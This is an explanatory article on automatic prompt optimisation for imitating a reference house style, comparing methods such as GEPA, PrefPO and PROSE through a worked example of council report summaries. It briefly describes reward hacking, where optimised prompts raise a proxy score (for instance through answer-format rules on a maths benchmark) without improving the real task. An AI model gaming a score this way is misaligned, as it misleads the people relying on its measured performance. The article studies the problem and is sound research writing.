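# Automatic prompt optimisation for matching a reference style: how rules are learned, what they change and when the gains last

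## What does it mean to optimise a prompt toward a reference style?

Automatic prompt optimisation uses a program, rather than a person, to find instructions that get a language model to do a task well. These instructions are part of a prompt, the text that the model receives and responds to. A prompt may also include worked examples, background and the input itself, as cameronrwolfe explains in *Automatic Prompt Optimization*. Small changes of wording can alter the output considerably, so people mostly write prompts by trial and error, changing a phrase, looking at the results and keeping the better version. The program automates this process. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as a search, with a space of possible prompts, a way of scoring each one, and a strategy for deciding what to try next.

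When the task is to imitate the style of a particular person or institution, the program also needs examples of their writing, called reference texts. The program usually uses two language models. The task model writes the drafts, and the optimiser model reads the drafts and their scores and proposes a revised prompt. Only the prompt changes, while the task model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, stay fixed.

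### Why the default voice is generic

A model asked only for a summary writes competent but generic prose, largely because of how it was trained. Developers first train a base model to predict the next word in a vast body of text by many writers. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, partly by having people pick the better of two replies. The winning replies have to please many raters with different tastes, and Cho, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Tuning-Free Personalized Alignment via Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning*, describe the result as alignment to "the collective voice of many". More data would not necessarily help because, according to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), raters tend to favour the reply to which the base model already gave the higher probability, even when both replies are equally correct. A model that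 learned their preferences perfectly would therefore still lean toward conventional prose.

Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, had base and post-trained versions of the same models continue the same human-written openings. Pangram, a program that classifies text as human or machine-written, flagged 9.2% of the base continuations and 98.5% of the post-trained ones. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, had versions of a single model from four stages of training continue stories from *The New Yorker*, writing workshops and a self-publishing site. The differences in style between the three sources were more than 90% smaller in the final model's continuations than in the human stories. This is the more worrying result for anyone with a house style to match, because the model was given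 at least 40% of each story and still wrote in much the same way whatever the source.

Base models already differ from human writers in style, and post-training widens the difference. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) compared 13 models, including base models, with human writing on 24 features, and every model diverged on at least 15. *SurfacePrint* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much post-training adds. Its detector, which uses only surface features such as punctuation, spacing and formatting, scored 0.771 on base models and 0.917 on their instruction-tuned versions, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Newer models don't clearly reduce the problem. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) found the 2025 generation less varied in grammar and vocabulary than its predecessors, while the variety of human news writing stayed about the same.

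Neither asking a model to imitate a writer nor editing its draft afterwards fully reproduces the writer's style. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), six models imitated individual reviewers, but each model's reviews still formed their own cluster in a plot of the results. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), Baumler, Bao and colleagues had 81 people edit machine drafts of personal texts such as wedding vows and apologies. The edits moved the drafts toward each person's own style, but by an automatic measure of style they stayed closer to machine text than to what the same people wrote unaided.

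### Style and content

Style is the way a text expresses its content. *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer* (2025) uses a definition from linguistics, in which style is the language habits of a person or group, and distinguishes it from register, which is how language varies with the situation. A house style combines the two because it consists of a group's habits in a recurring situation. In practice, it covers word choice, sentence length, structure, tone and formatting. *CoCoNUTS* (2025) adds the order of arguments and the statistical patterns that writers leave without noticing.

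The definition is hard to apply because a single word can carry both style and content. "The council slashed the budget" differs in tone from "the council reduced the budget", but it also implies a larger cut. *Text Style Transfer* (2024) notes that research on text style transfer, the task of changing a text's style while keeping its content, has sometimes assumed that each word carries either style or content, never both.

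Attempts to separate style from content automatically have had mixed results. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026) describes one with 20,000 news headlines. A language model produced pairs with the same content in different styles, and pairs with different content in the same style, to teach a second system to recognise style. The second system learned mostly the grammatical structure of headlines, partly because the instruction to keep style constant had mainly kept that structure constant. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025) treats the separation as an open question, and cites work in which many supposedly topic-neutral features of style varied with the topic. In the graded essays that *Content vs. Form* (2026) analysed, style measures accounted for about 98% of the variation in scores that content measures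 could explain. This suggests that style and content can be closely related, though the figure concerns only what predicts a grade, not everything a text contains.

### An office with forty summaries

Suppose a town council has 40 approved summaries of committee reports, each filed with its report, and wants a language model to write new summaries in the same house style.

The office could ask its editors to write the rules down, which editors can sometimes do. In *Editorial Alignment*, Enni, Bilstrup and colleagues (2026) ran two workshops where the editors of a Nordic online encyclopedia produced a written standard for machine-generated text. The editors worked on actual samples because an experienced editor may see at once that a passage breaks the standard, yet be unable to state the principle beforehand. The approved summaries reflect that judgement even where nobody has put it into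 words, and the program tries to recover the rules from them.

The search starts from a seed prompt, which can be very plain. The table gives an invented example of what happens next.

| Item | Text |
|---|---|
| Seed prompt | Summarise the report below in one short paragraph. |
| Draft by the task model | This report provides a comprehensive overview of the proposed speed reduction on Mill Lane. After careful consideration of traffic data and community feedback, the transport committee approved a 20 mph limit, underscoring its commitment to road safety. The £18,000 measure takes effect on 1 March, with a review after one year. |
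| Reference text | The transport committee approved a 20 mph limit on Mill Lane from 1 March. It will cost £18,000. Two residents objected. Officers will review the limit after a year. |
| Learned rule | Open with the decision: who decided what, and from when. |

A learned rule is an instruction that the search, not a person, added to the prompt. With this rule in place, the next draft would probably begin with the committee's decision, but it might keep its remark about commitment to road safety until another rule addresses it. Prompts can grow much longer this way. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the optimiser of that name, shows a one-line seed prompt for writing search queries beside the learned version, which runs to several headed lists of advice.

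The reference text also mentions two objectors, whom the draft leaves out. This difference may be partly a matter of style. If all 40 summaries record objections, doing so is a habit of the office and a good rule would cover it, though it is also a decision about which facts to include. But a rule to mention two residents would put the content of one report into the summaries of all the others.

### The objective

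Write *x* for a report, *y* for its approved summary, *p* for a prompt, and *M(p, x)* for the summary that the task model writes from that prompt and that report. A scoring function *s* compares the output with *y* and returns a number. The average score of a prompt over a set *D* of such pairs is

$$\hat{S}(p, D) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x,y) \in D} s\big(M(p,x),\, y\big)$$

and the search looks for the prompt with the highest average on a validation set:

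$$p^{*} = \arg\max_{p} \hat{S}(p, D_{\text{val}})$$

*Adaptive Prompt Structure Factorization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the standard objective for models that one can only query. The function *M* stays the same because the model's weights are fixed. Agrawal and colleagues start from the more general problem of choosing prompts and weights together, then freeze the weights.

Liu and colleagues test their method on reasoning benchmarks, where *y* is the right answer and *s* can check whether the output matches it. Style cannot be checked this way, because a report has many good summaries and a draft can be perfectly in the house style without sharing a sentence with the approved version. Instead, *s* has to measure some kind of resemblance. The average of *s* is the proxy score, which the search maximises as a substitute for the style that people want. Average sentence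 length could serve as a proxy, although a rather poor one.

A common choice is an LLM judge, a language model that scores a text or picks the better of two. In Cho and colleagues' evaluation, the judge receives two candidate texts and five real ones by the author, and picks the candidate closer in style. In *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025), the judge grades how well a text matches each of a writer's preferences, from −2 for a clear contradiction to +2 for a clear match.

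Besides the gap between the score and the style, there is a gap between the validation set and all the reports the office will have to summarise. The office cares about all of them, but the validation set is a small sample. *Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers* (2026) defines the aim as *J(p)*, the expected reward of a prompt over all possible inputs, and treats the validation score as an estimate of it. With few texts, the estimate is coarse. For example, a judge might compare drafts from a new prompt and the seed prompt on ten reports. If the new prompt is no better than the seed, and so has an even chance on each report, it will still win six or more about 38% of the time.

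### Training, validation and test texts

The office should therefore shuffle its 40 summaries, keeping each with its report, and use 20 for training, 10 for validation and 10 for testing.

The task model drafts summaries of the 20 training reports, and the optimiser model compares these drafts with the approved versions and suggests changes to the prompt. The program then runs each candidate prompt on the 10 validation reports and keeps the one that scores best. It may test dozens of candidates, and the more it tests, the more likely it is that the best score partly reflects luck or overfitting, which is improvement on the texts used in the search that does not carry over to others. The office therefore leaves the test texts untouched until the search is over, then runs the chosen prompt on them once to get a more reliable score.

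*A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht, 2026) applied this scheme to six benchmarks of reasoning and factual questions, with 200 test questions for each. The optimised prompts averaged between 74.0% and 74.3% on the test questions, while plain, unoptimised prompts averaged 74.5%. This is weak evidence about the method because the study used one small model and at most three rounds of search, and none of the tasks involved writing style. The results still support using a test set, because the search returns the prompt with the best validation score even if nothing has improved.

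Collections of personal writing can be much smaller than the office's. Cho and colleagues had 12 texts per author, which they split into sets of seven, two and three.

### Why not retrain the model, or paste in samples?

Fine-tuning would change the model's weights by training it further on the approved summaries. Pasting a few of those summaries into the prompt as in-context examples leaves the weights unchanged, and the model has to infer what the examples have in common. Prompt optimisation also leaves the weights unchanged, but tries to state those common features in words.

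Fine-tuning can match a style more closely than instructions can. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), readers with graduate training in creative writing found a prompted imitation of the novelist Junot Díaz full of clichés, but preferred the output of a model fine-tuned on all of his books to imitations by human writers. An office with 40 short summaries has far less text to train on, and it may not be able to fine-tune at all. Companies offer many of the best models only through an API, a service that returns text but gives no access to the weights, so customers can fine-tune these models only if the company sells that option. OpenAI is closing its self-serve option, according to its *Deprecations* page. Organisations that had never fine-tuned a model have been unable to start since May 7, 2026, and the remaining customers can create no new jobs from January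 6, 2027. In *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, davevoutila (2026) promised current customers of Microsoft's platform continued training, but only of those two older models.

Pasted samples need little data and no access to the weights, but, as Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues argue, they are not in a form that people can interpret and control. An editor who disagrees with a written rule such as "open with the decision" can delete it or add an exception for reports that contain no decision. If five sample summaries have somehow led the model to mention objectors who do not exist, it is much less clear what the editor should do.

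Whether the office should rely on the optimised prompt depends on three questions. How does a program turn drafts and scores into usable rules? Do the rules improve the match to the house style, or do they only raise the score used to measure it, a problem known as reward hacking? Will they still work next year, on other kinds of report, for a different writer or with a newer model?

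## How does an optimiser search for better instructions?

Most prompt optimisers propose a prompt, run it, score the resulting drafts, and keep or discard the prompt, then repeat until their budget runs out.

An optimiser model searches by trial and error because gradients, which developers use to train a neural network's weights, do not apply to prompts. Gradients measure how a small change to each weight would change the result. As cameronrwolfe explains, a prompt consists of separate words, which cannot be changed by small amounts, and a model behind an API gives no access to its gradients anyway. Methods differ mainly in what the optimiser model receives before it proposes a new prompt. This can be a list of earlier prompts and their scores, or it can include the drafts themselves and a written account of their faults.

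### Early methods, 2022 to 2024

An early attempt at style transfer, *RLPROMPT* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2022), searched for prompts made of five tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The prompts were meant to make the small model GPT-2 rewrite a sentence in another style, mainly by turning negative Yelp reviews into positive ones. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, so there are roughly 3 × 10²³ possible prompts, which is too many to try. Deng and colleagues therefore trained a small network to pick the tokens one at a time, using reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things and does more of whatever earns a higher reward. The reward was the sum of a score for keeping the content and a score for showing the target style.

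The learned prompts averaged 61.4 on a combined measure of content, style and fluency, against 53.4 for prompts that people wrote. However, one of them was "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either", which is of little use to an editor. When Deng and colleagues restricted the search to fluent phrases, it found prompts such as "I love my life (", which is also of little use to an editor, and the score for keeping the content fell from 72.1 to 52.4.

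Later methods mostly have a general-purpose language model write the prompts, which keeps them readable. In OPRO, from 2023, the optimiser model receives past prompts with their scores and tries to write a better one. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) object in *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* that a score does not show what a prompt gets wrong. Suppose "Summarise the report" scored 0.41 for the council and "Summarise the report formally" scored 0.52. The optimiser model might infer that formality helps, but it could not tell from the scores that both prompts produce drafts that bury the decision.

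TextGrad, from 2024, has a language model criticise the output and then uses the criticism to revise the prompt. The name compares the criticism to a gradient because it indicates which way to change the text, though the method involves no calculus. According to Agrawal and colleagues, TextGrad always builds on the best-scoring prompt so far.

MIPROv2, also from 2024, searches over combinations of instructions and in-context examples. At its heaviest setting it prepares 18 candidate instructions and 18 sets of examples, giving 324 combinations for a single prompt. It tests some of these, estimates from the scores which instructions and examples work well, and uses the estimates to choose what to test next. It gets the examples by running the system on training inputs and keeping successful outputs. Success is easy to define when a question has a right answer, but for house style someone would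 have to decide how high a summary must score to count as a success.

### How GEPA works

Agrawal and colleagues released GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto) in July 2025. It gives its optimiser model both drafts and feedback, and keeps a pool of prompts to build on. With the council's 20 training reports and 10 validation reports, GEPA would run as follows.

1. **Start the pool.** The program scores the seed prompt on all 10 validation texts and makes it the first candidate in the pool.
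2. **Choose a parent.** The program picks a prompt from the pool to revise, using a rule known as Pareto sampling.
3. **Write drafts.** The task model uses the parent prompt on a minibatch, a small random sample of the training texts. Agrawal and colleagues used three at a time.
4. **Reflect.** The optimiser model receives the parent prompt, the reports, the drafts, their scores and any written feedback. It works out what went wrong and writes a new prompt.
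5. **Test the new prompt.** The task model summarises the same three reports with the new prompt. If the average score has not improved, the program discards the prompt and goes back to step 2.
6. **Validate.** If the score has improved, the program runs the new prompt on all 10 validation texts, records the score for each, and adds the prompt to the pool.

The search stops when the program has used up its budget of rollouts, where a rollout is one run of the task model plus the scoring of its output. GEPA then returns the prompt with the highest average validation score.

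The written feedback in step 4 depends on the task. For code, it might be the compiler's error message. For the council, an LLM judge could give reasons for its score, or the optimiser model could compare the draft with the approved summary and list the differences. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that explanations from human graders could also serve as feedback, so an editor's comments on a few drafts could be used here too.

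The council would probably have to change GEPA's standing instruction to the optimiser model. It includes the sentence "Identify all niche and domain specific factual information about the task" and requires that information in the new prompt, because the task model may not have it later. This makes sense for answering questions, but with summaries it could put the £18,000 cost of the Mill Lane speed limit into a prompt meant for all the other reports too.

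A rejected proposal uses six rollouts, three with the old prompt and three with the new one, while an accepted proposal uses 16. With 250 rollouts, ten of which are used on the seed prompt, the office could try between 15 and 40 proposals. But three texts are an even weaker test than ten. If ties are rare, a new prompt that is no better than its parent will pass about half the time, so many useless revisions will enter the pool, and the office will have to use the validation scores to filter them out. In Agrawal and colleagues' experiments, GEPA used most of its total rollout budget on validation, and needed only 79 to 737 rollouts on training examples to reach its best performance.

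GEPA has an optional step, Merge, for systems that use several prompts in sequence. It combines one prompt from one line of revisions with a different prompt from another line, so it does not apply to an office that uses a single prompt.

### Choosing which prompt to revise

The simplest way to choose a parent is greedy search, which always revises the prompt with the highest average score. Agrawal and colleagues found that this often gets stuck. The program finds one decent approach and uses up the budget trying to refine it, without testing any others.

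Pareto sampling also gives a chance to prompts that do best on particular texts. For each validation text, the program finds the prompt or prompts with the highest score. If *f(k)* is the number of texts on which prompt *k* has the highest score, the program picks that prompt with probability

$$P(k) = \frac{f(k)}{\sum_j f(j)}$$

The table shows three prompts and, for simplicity, four validation texts, with the best score for each text in bold.

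| Prompt | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 | Text 4 | Average | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **0.9** | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.500 | 1/4 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | **0.6** | **0.6** | 0.600 | 1/2 |
| C | 0.3 | **0.8** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.525 | 1/4 |

Greedy search always revises B while B has the highest average. Pareto sampling picks B half the time, because B leads on two of the four texts, and picks A and C a quarter of the time each. This could help the council if A contains a good rule for one kind of report but works badly for the others. The optimiser model might fix A's faults and keep the good rule, which greedy search would never use.

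Before sampling, GEPA removes any prompt that another prompt dominates, meaning that the other scores at least as high on every text and higher on at least one. Suppose a prompt D scored 0.9, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4. It would tie with A for the best score on text 1, but GEPA would still remove it because A scores at least as high on every text and higher on two.

Under this rule, the program would never choose a prompt that scored 0.59 on all four texts as a parent, even though it would have the second-highest average, because it wouldn't have the top score on any text. A poor prompt, meanwhile, can become eligible through a single lucky score from an inconsistent judge. Neither problem directly affects the final choice, because GEPA returns the prompt with the best average, which here would be B.

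Agrawal and colleagues compared the selection rules on four tasks with the model Qwen3 8B. Pareto sampling raised the average score by 12.4 points over the unoptimised prompts, compared with 6.1 for greedy search and 5.1 for beam search, which keeps the top four prompts. The difference is large, but later work with greedy methods makes it doubtful that Pareto sampling is necessary.

### How well GEPA performed

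The main comparison used six tasks. HotpotQA consists of questions that require information from several documents, HoVer requires finding the documents needed to check a claim, and IFBench tests whether a model follows precise instructions about its output. AIME-2025 and LiveBench-Math are sets of mathematics problems. In PUPA, a trusted model removes private details from a user's request before passing it to an outside model.

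Agrawal and colleagues used Qwen3 8B to compare GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes the model's weights. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts per task, while GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051. GEPA's average score was 54.9, compared with 48.9 for GRPO, 47.8 for MIPROv2 and 45.2 for the unoptimised prompts. GEPA beat GRPO by 19 points on HotpotQA and by less than one point on LiveBench-Math, but lost by six points on AIME-2025.

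With GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA averaged 65.2, against 59.1 for TextGrad, 58.7 for MIPROv2 and 53.0 for the unoptimised prompts. Its lead over MIPROv2 ranged from 2.3 points on LiveBench-Math to 11.1 on PUPA. GEPA and MIPROv2 had budgets within about 10% of each other, so a longer run does not explain GEPA's lead.

Each of these results is a single score for one method, model and task, with no margin of error. Repeating the search with the same settings could produce a different prompt and a different score. The smaller differences in score are therefore not very informative, particularly on AIME-2025, which has only 30 questions, although Agrawal and colleagues ran each question five times.

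It is also unclear how much of this would carry over to style, because most of the tasks have answers that a program can check, so the feedback can list exactly which documents are missing or which instructions the output broke. PUPA is the closest to ordinary writing, but even there half the task is to avoid leaking specific information.

When answers can be checked, a prompt can also score higher for reasons that have little to do with doing the task better. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, from 85.2% to 90.8%. The learned prompt required only the final answer in a specified format, such as exact values instead of decimals, which turned some near misses into exact matches. Format rules can also help match a house style, but a summary in the right format can still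 sound wrong.

### Searching by preference

*PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) is based on the idea that choosing the better of two outputs is easier than scoring each one accurately. The method, released in March 2026, needs only a starting prompt and a written description of good output, which makes it a good candidate for style, where there is no answer key.

PrefPO also keeps a pool of prompts. If the user supplies only one, a language model writes a variant of it. In each round, the program draws two prompts at random and the task model produces outputs with each. An LLM judge compares the outputs against the written criteria, picks the better set and gives feedback. The judge does not see the prompts, so it can assess them only by their outputs. The optimiser model then uses the feedback to rewrite the losing prompt, and the new version joins the pool.

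The losing prompt is the one revised because the feedback mostly concerns its faults, and the revision can turn out better than anything already in the pool. Singhal and colleagues ran 15 rounds. They also tried drawing the prompts with the highest Elo ratings, a system used to rank chess players, instead of drawing at random, and found no improvement. They suspect that one verdict per match gave too little information to rank the prompts.

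One comparison measured accuracy on nine reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, with GPT-4o as the task model and GPT-5 as both judge and optimiser. Averaged over 10 runs per task, PrefPO scored 87.5%, MIPROv2 87.3%, GEPA 87.0% and TextGrad 85.0%. PrefPO came first among the optimisers on four of the nine tasks, but the leading methods mostly differed by no more than one standard deviation, so they were close to tied.

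The judge had the correct answers in those runs. Without them, PrefPO's average fell to 83.9%. Accuracy changed little on most tasks, but it dropped from 81.8% to 67.7% on Disambiguation, which involves working out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. More training examples did not help, probably because the judge could not reliably tell the better outputs from the worse ones. The same problem could arise with house style if the judge cannot recognise it, because its preferences would then mislead the search.

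The most open-ended test in Singhal and colleagues' study, IFEval-Hard, consists of 148 requests with instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. PrefPO found prompts that passed all 20 repeated attempts for 82.4% of the requests, against 84.5% for TextGrad, with widely overlapping margins of error. PrefPO also produced shorter prompts and gamed the criteria less often. Upgrading the optimiser model from GPT-4o to GPT-5 added 11.5 points, while upgrading the judge added 6.1. The judge might matter more for style, which the study did not test, because it is harder to judge whether a summary sounds like the council than whether it has 300 words.

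To use PrefPO, the council could describe its style in the criteria and give the judge several approved summaries to compare with the outputs. It would still need a way to choose the final prompt, because house style has no clear pass mark. For IFEval-Hard, Singhal and colleagues could stop at the first prompt that passed every attempt.

*LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) describes a program that uses an LLM judge to compare the outputs of two prompts on the same input, then repeats this for different pairs and inputs. Ideally, it finds a Condorcet winner, a prompt that beats every other prompt more than half the time. If there is none, the program can rank prompts by their Copeland score, the number of opponents each one beats.

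In the earlier example, if the judge always prefers the draft with the higher score, B beats each of the other two on three of the four texts, so it is the Condorcet winner. C beats A on two texts, loses on one and ties on the other. The Copeland scores are therefore 2 for B, 1 for C and 0 for A. Counting wins ignores their size, so A's large lead on text 1 counts for no more than B's small lead on text 3. But it doesn't rely on a score of 0.9 meaning the same thing from one report to the next.

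### Which method wins under equal budgets?

No optimiser consistently scores highest. The table gives average scores from four comparisons. The rows use different tasks and models, so scores can only be compared within a row.

| Comparison | Unoptimised | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad | OPRO | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrawal and colleagues, GPT-4.1 Mini | 53.0 | 65.2 | 58.7 | 59.1 | – | – |
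| Singhal and colleagues, nine tasks | 71.3 | 87.0 | 87.3 | 85.0 | – | 87.5 (PrefPO) |
| Liu and colleagues, 250 rollouts | 59.0 | 59.9 | 61.0 | – | 61.5 | 63.5 (BudgetAPO) |
| Weak seed prompts | 31.1 | 70.9 | 44.0 | – | – | 74.7 (ESPO) |

In every row, the method whose developers ran the comparison has the best score. The developers chose the tasks, the budget and the seed prompts, and these choices can change the ranking even without cheating.

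GEPA depends heavily on its budget. Liu and colleagues gave six optimisers 250 rollouts each and tested them on seven benchmarks with five task models, with three runs per combination. GEPA returned the seed prompt unchanged in 86% of its runs, mainly because it first had to score the seed on a validation set that often had 300 examples, which left no rollouts for the search. With one of the models, GEPA needed 500 rollouts to match what Liu and colleagues' own optimiser, BudgetAPO, achieved with 100. The council would not have quite the same problem because it has only 10 validation texts, though its scores would be noisier.

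BudgetAPO deals with noise by measuring it first. It scores the seed prompt on 16 examples and calculates the standard deviation σ of the scores. It then sets the number of examples for later tests to

$$s = \left(\frac{\sigma}{0.10}\right)^2$$

with a minimum of 10 and a maximum of 30. This aims for a standard error of 0.10 in the average score. On one set of graduate-level questions σ was about 0.48, so the program used about 23 examples. Every new prompt faces the same examples as the current best, which removes some of the luck in which examples it happens to get.

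BudgetAPO shows the optimiser model up to three failed outputs. With one task model, removing them lowered the average by 0.9 points, while replacing them with a count of each type of failure lowered it by 8.8 points across nine comparisons. It seems that a poor summary of the failures can be more harmful than showing the optimiser none.

The starting prompt can matter even more than the budget. *ESPO* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests optimisers on deliberately bad starting prompts, such as one telling the model to refuse to answer. GEPA recovered fairly well but MIPROv2 often did not, which explains most of the 27-point gap between them. The result is relevant to someone who starts with misleading instructions, but the council's seed prompt is merely plain.

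ESPO has the optimiser model sort all the training errors into three to seven patterns before it proposes any prompts. Its developers estimate that GEPA would need about 15 rounds to see every pattern, because it looks at only a few errors at a time. ESPO then writes candidate prompts that address the error patterns, merge redundant rules, soften rules that apply too often, or add facts. It draws 20 random samples with replacement from the 30 validation examples and picks the prompt that ranks first in the most samples.

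In a test on classifying tweets, this selection step alone added 3.6 points to GEPA's score, and all the changes together added 6.2. The margin of error for a single score was almost four points, so only the combined gain is reasonably clear. Resampling also gives no information about texts outside the original 30, so a prompt that scored well on those texts by chance will tend to score well in the samples too.

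### Simpler searches

Some recent optimisers use a simpler search. In *Simplicity is Enough*, Dumitrescu, Rusu and colleagues (2026) replaced GEPA's pool with a single agent, a language model that can call tools and decide what to do next. The agent, ReAPO, runs the current prompt on the training set, examines up to 15 of the worst results and writes a revision. If the score drops, it normally goes back to the previous version. ReAPO matched or beat GEPA on most of the same six tasks while using two to seven times fewer rollouts. *GEPA-Curator* (2026) also builds on a simpler, greedy version of GEPA without Pareto selection.

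Dumitrescu and colleagues also scored the prompts that GEPA's developers had released, five times each. On IFBench, GEPA's prompts averaged 50.8 and MIPROv2's averaged 51.6. Agrawal and colleagues had reported 52.7 and 49.2, so GEPA's 3.5-point lead became a 0.8-point deficit with the same prompts. This is strong evidence against choosing an optimiser based on small differences between single runs.

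With GPT-5 as the optimiser model, ReAPO did almost as well on public benchmarks without its tools for examining errors, but it did substantially worse without them on specialised tasks from real companies, which are unlikely to appear in a model's training data. Dumitrescu and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 had already learned the patterns of the public benchmarks. It is much less likely to have learned how one council writes its summaries, so an optimiser model that doesn't examine the drafts is unlikely to produce good rules for that council.

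Zhou and Cheng (2026), in *Explore More, Validate Less*, kept a pool of prompts but ran fewer full validations. Their program first collects 100 prompts that improved on small groups of training examples, then runs 20 of them on the full validation set. It chooses the 20 either at random or with a small network that predicts which will score well. One of the two versions came first in seven of ten comparisons, using 20 full validations to GEPA's 30, though having two entries gave them a better chance of leading. Neither version consistently beat the other, so the network was not clearly better than picking at random.

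*RLPE* (2026) returns to reinforcement learning in a different form, using it to train a language model to write prompts for other models. The trained model must write its prompt without the validation scores that GEPA and TextGrad use to choose theirs.

*Adaptive Text Anonymization* (2026) contains the equal-budget test closest to the council's problem. Its task model rewrites texts to hide personal information while keeping them useful. On one of two tasks, MIPROv2 reached about 0.62. GEPA reached 0.69 when the optimiser model received simple scores, but only 0.56 when it received detailed feedback from the start. A version that began with simple scores and then switched to detailed feedback did best, at 0.74. Giving the optimiser model more information is not always better, at least early in the search.

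A fixed prompt can also beat all of these methods. In *MAGE* (2026), a ready-made prompt for solving mathematics problems step by step scored 70.0%, higher than every optimiser that relied on written reflection. MIPROv2 started from a step-by-step prompt that scored 71.1% and ended at 68.9%. The council should therefore compare any learned prompt with both the one-line seed and the best instructions its editors can write.

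## How are style rules drawn from comparing a draft with a reference?

A reference text is more useful to the optimiser model than a score alone because it shows what the draft should have looked like. However, the draft and the reference will differ in many ways, and only some of those differences reflect the habits of the reference's writer.

### Learning from edits

CIPHER learns from the changes people make to a model's drafts. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, designed it for writing assistants, whose users often correct a draft before sending it and so produce examples without extra work.

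1. The program finds the most similar earlier documents and retrieves the preferences stored with them.
2. The language model merges these preferences into one description and writes a draft that follows it.
3. The user edits the draft.
4. If the edits are substantial, the model writes a short description of the preference that would explain them, such as "bullet points". Otherwise, the program keeps the description it has just used.
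5. The program stores the description with the document.

The model doesn't explain very small edits because, given two nearly identical texts, it would infer that the user has no preferences.

Gao and colleagues had GPT-4 write the drafts and also play the user, with a different hidden preference for each kind of document. Over 200 documents, CIPHER reduced the number of tokens that the user inserted, deleted or replaced by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, compared with no learning. A model given the true preferences reduced editing by 86% for summaries and 94% for emails, so CIPHER still had a lot of room for improvement.

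Keeping separate preferences for different kinds of document was important. Two simpler methods, which learned one preference and applied it to everything, led to 20% and 35% more editing of summaries than no learning. If the council summarises planning decisions differently from budget reports, a single set of learned rules could also lead to more editing than having none.

Some of the learned preferences were also wrong. For abstracts of research papers, the simulated user wanted tweets in simple English with emojis. By the 20th document, CIPHER's inferred preferences included emojis, but they also included bullet points, which were still there at the 193rd.

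Real people are harder to learn from than simulated ones. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, tested a simplified method of this kind, without the retrieval step. When GPT-4o played the user, a single edit improved the next summary, and later edits added nothing. With 30 human participants, drafts written from learned preferences needed less editing by the end. But Gröner and Chiou doubt that the method was responsible, because all eight people who received those drafts seemed to have just cut sentences, perhaps out of tiredness. The sample is too small to settle the matter, especially as the researchers excluded more than half of those who finished the task, mostly for rushing or leaving the first summary unchanged.

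One learned preference was that the user had "shortened the summary significantly". This was true, but it didn't include the summary's length before or after the edit, and later summaries got no shorter. A limit of 40 words would probably have worked better.

### How PROSE works

Edits are also a biased record of what someone wants, because people keep much of the draft they start from. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues illustrate this with an article about hot dogs. The model wrongly assumes that the user likes a question-and-answer format and summarises the article that way. The simulated user, who wants a text for young children, simplifies the words but leaves the questions in place. A program that learns from this edit could easily take it as confirmation that the user likes the format.

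PROSE, released in May 2025, instead compares drafts with texts that the user wrote independently. This suits the council, whose editors wrote the approved summaries without seeing any drafts. For each new text the user writes, PROSE takes these steps.

1. **Draft.** The program retrieves the rules learned from up to three similar earlier texts, and the model merges them and writes a draft.
2. **Compare.** The model receives the draft, the user's text and the current description of the style. It revises the description to reduce the difference, making as few changes as possible.
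3. **Repeat.** The model writes another draft from the new description and compares again. It stops when the draft matches the user's text exactly, when the description no longer changes, or after five rounds.
4. **Break down.** The model splits the descriptions from all the rounds into separate rules.
5. **Verify.** An LLM judge checks each rule against the user's earlier texts and scores it from −2 (contradicted) to 2 (confirmed).
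6. **Prune.** The program drops any rule whose average score is too low.

For a rule *r* and earlier texts *w*₁ to *w*ₙ, the average is

$$v(r) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} j(r, w_i)$$

where *j* is the judge's score. The program keeps the rule if *v(r)* reaches a threshold, which Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues set between 0.25 and 0.75 depending on the model.

### One cycle at the council

Suppose PROSE has processed three approved summaries, on library opening hours, allotment rents and a playground contract, and now reaches the Mill Lane report. Its first draft begins "This report provides a comprehensive overview", while the approved summary begins with the committee's decision. The model compares the two and writes three rules: open with the decision, give the new speed limit, and mention objections from residents.

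The second draft follows all three but still praises the committee's commitment to road safety, so the model adds a rule against commenting on the decision. The description stays the same in the third round, and the program moves on to verification. With a threshold of 0.5, the invented scores might look like this.

| Rule | Library | Allotments | Playground | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
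| Open with the decision: who decided what, and from when | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 | Kept |
| Do not comment on the importance of the decision | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.33 | Kept |
| Give the new speed limit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Dropped |
| Mention objections from residents | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Dropped |

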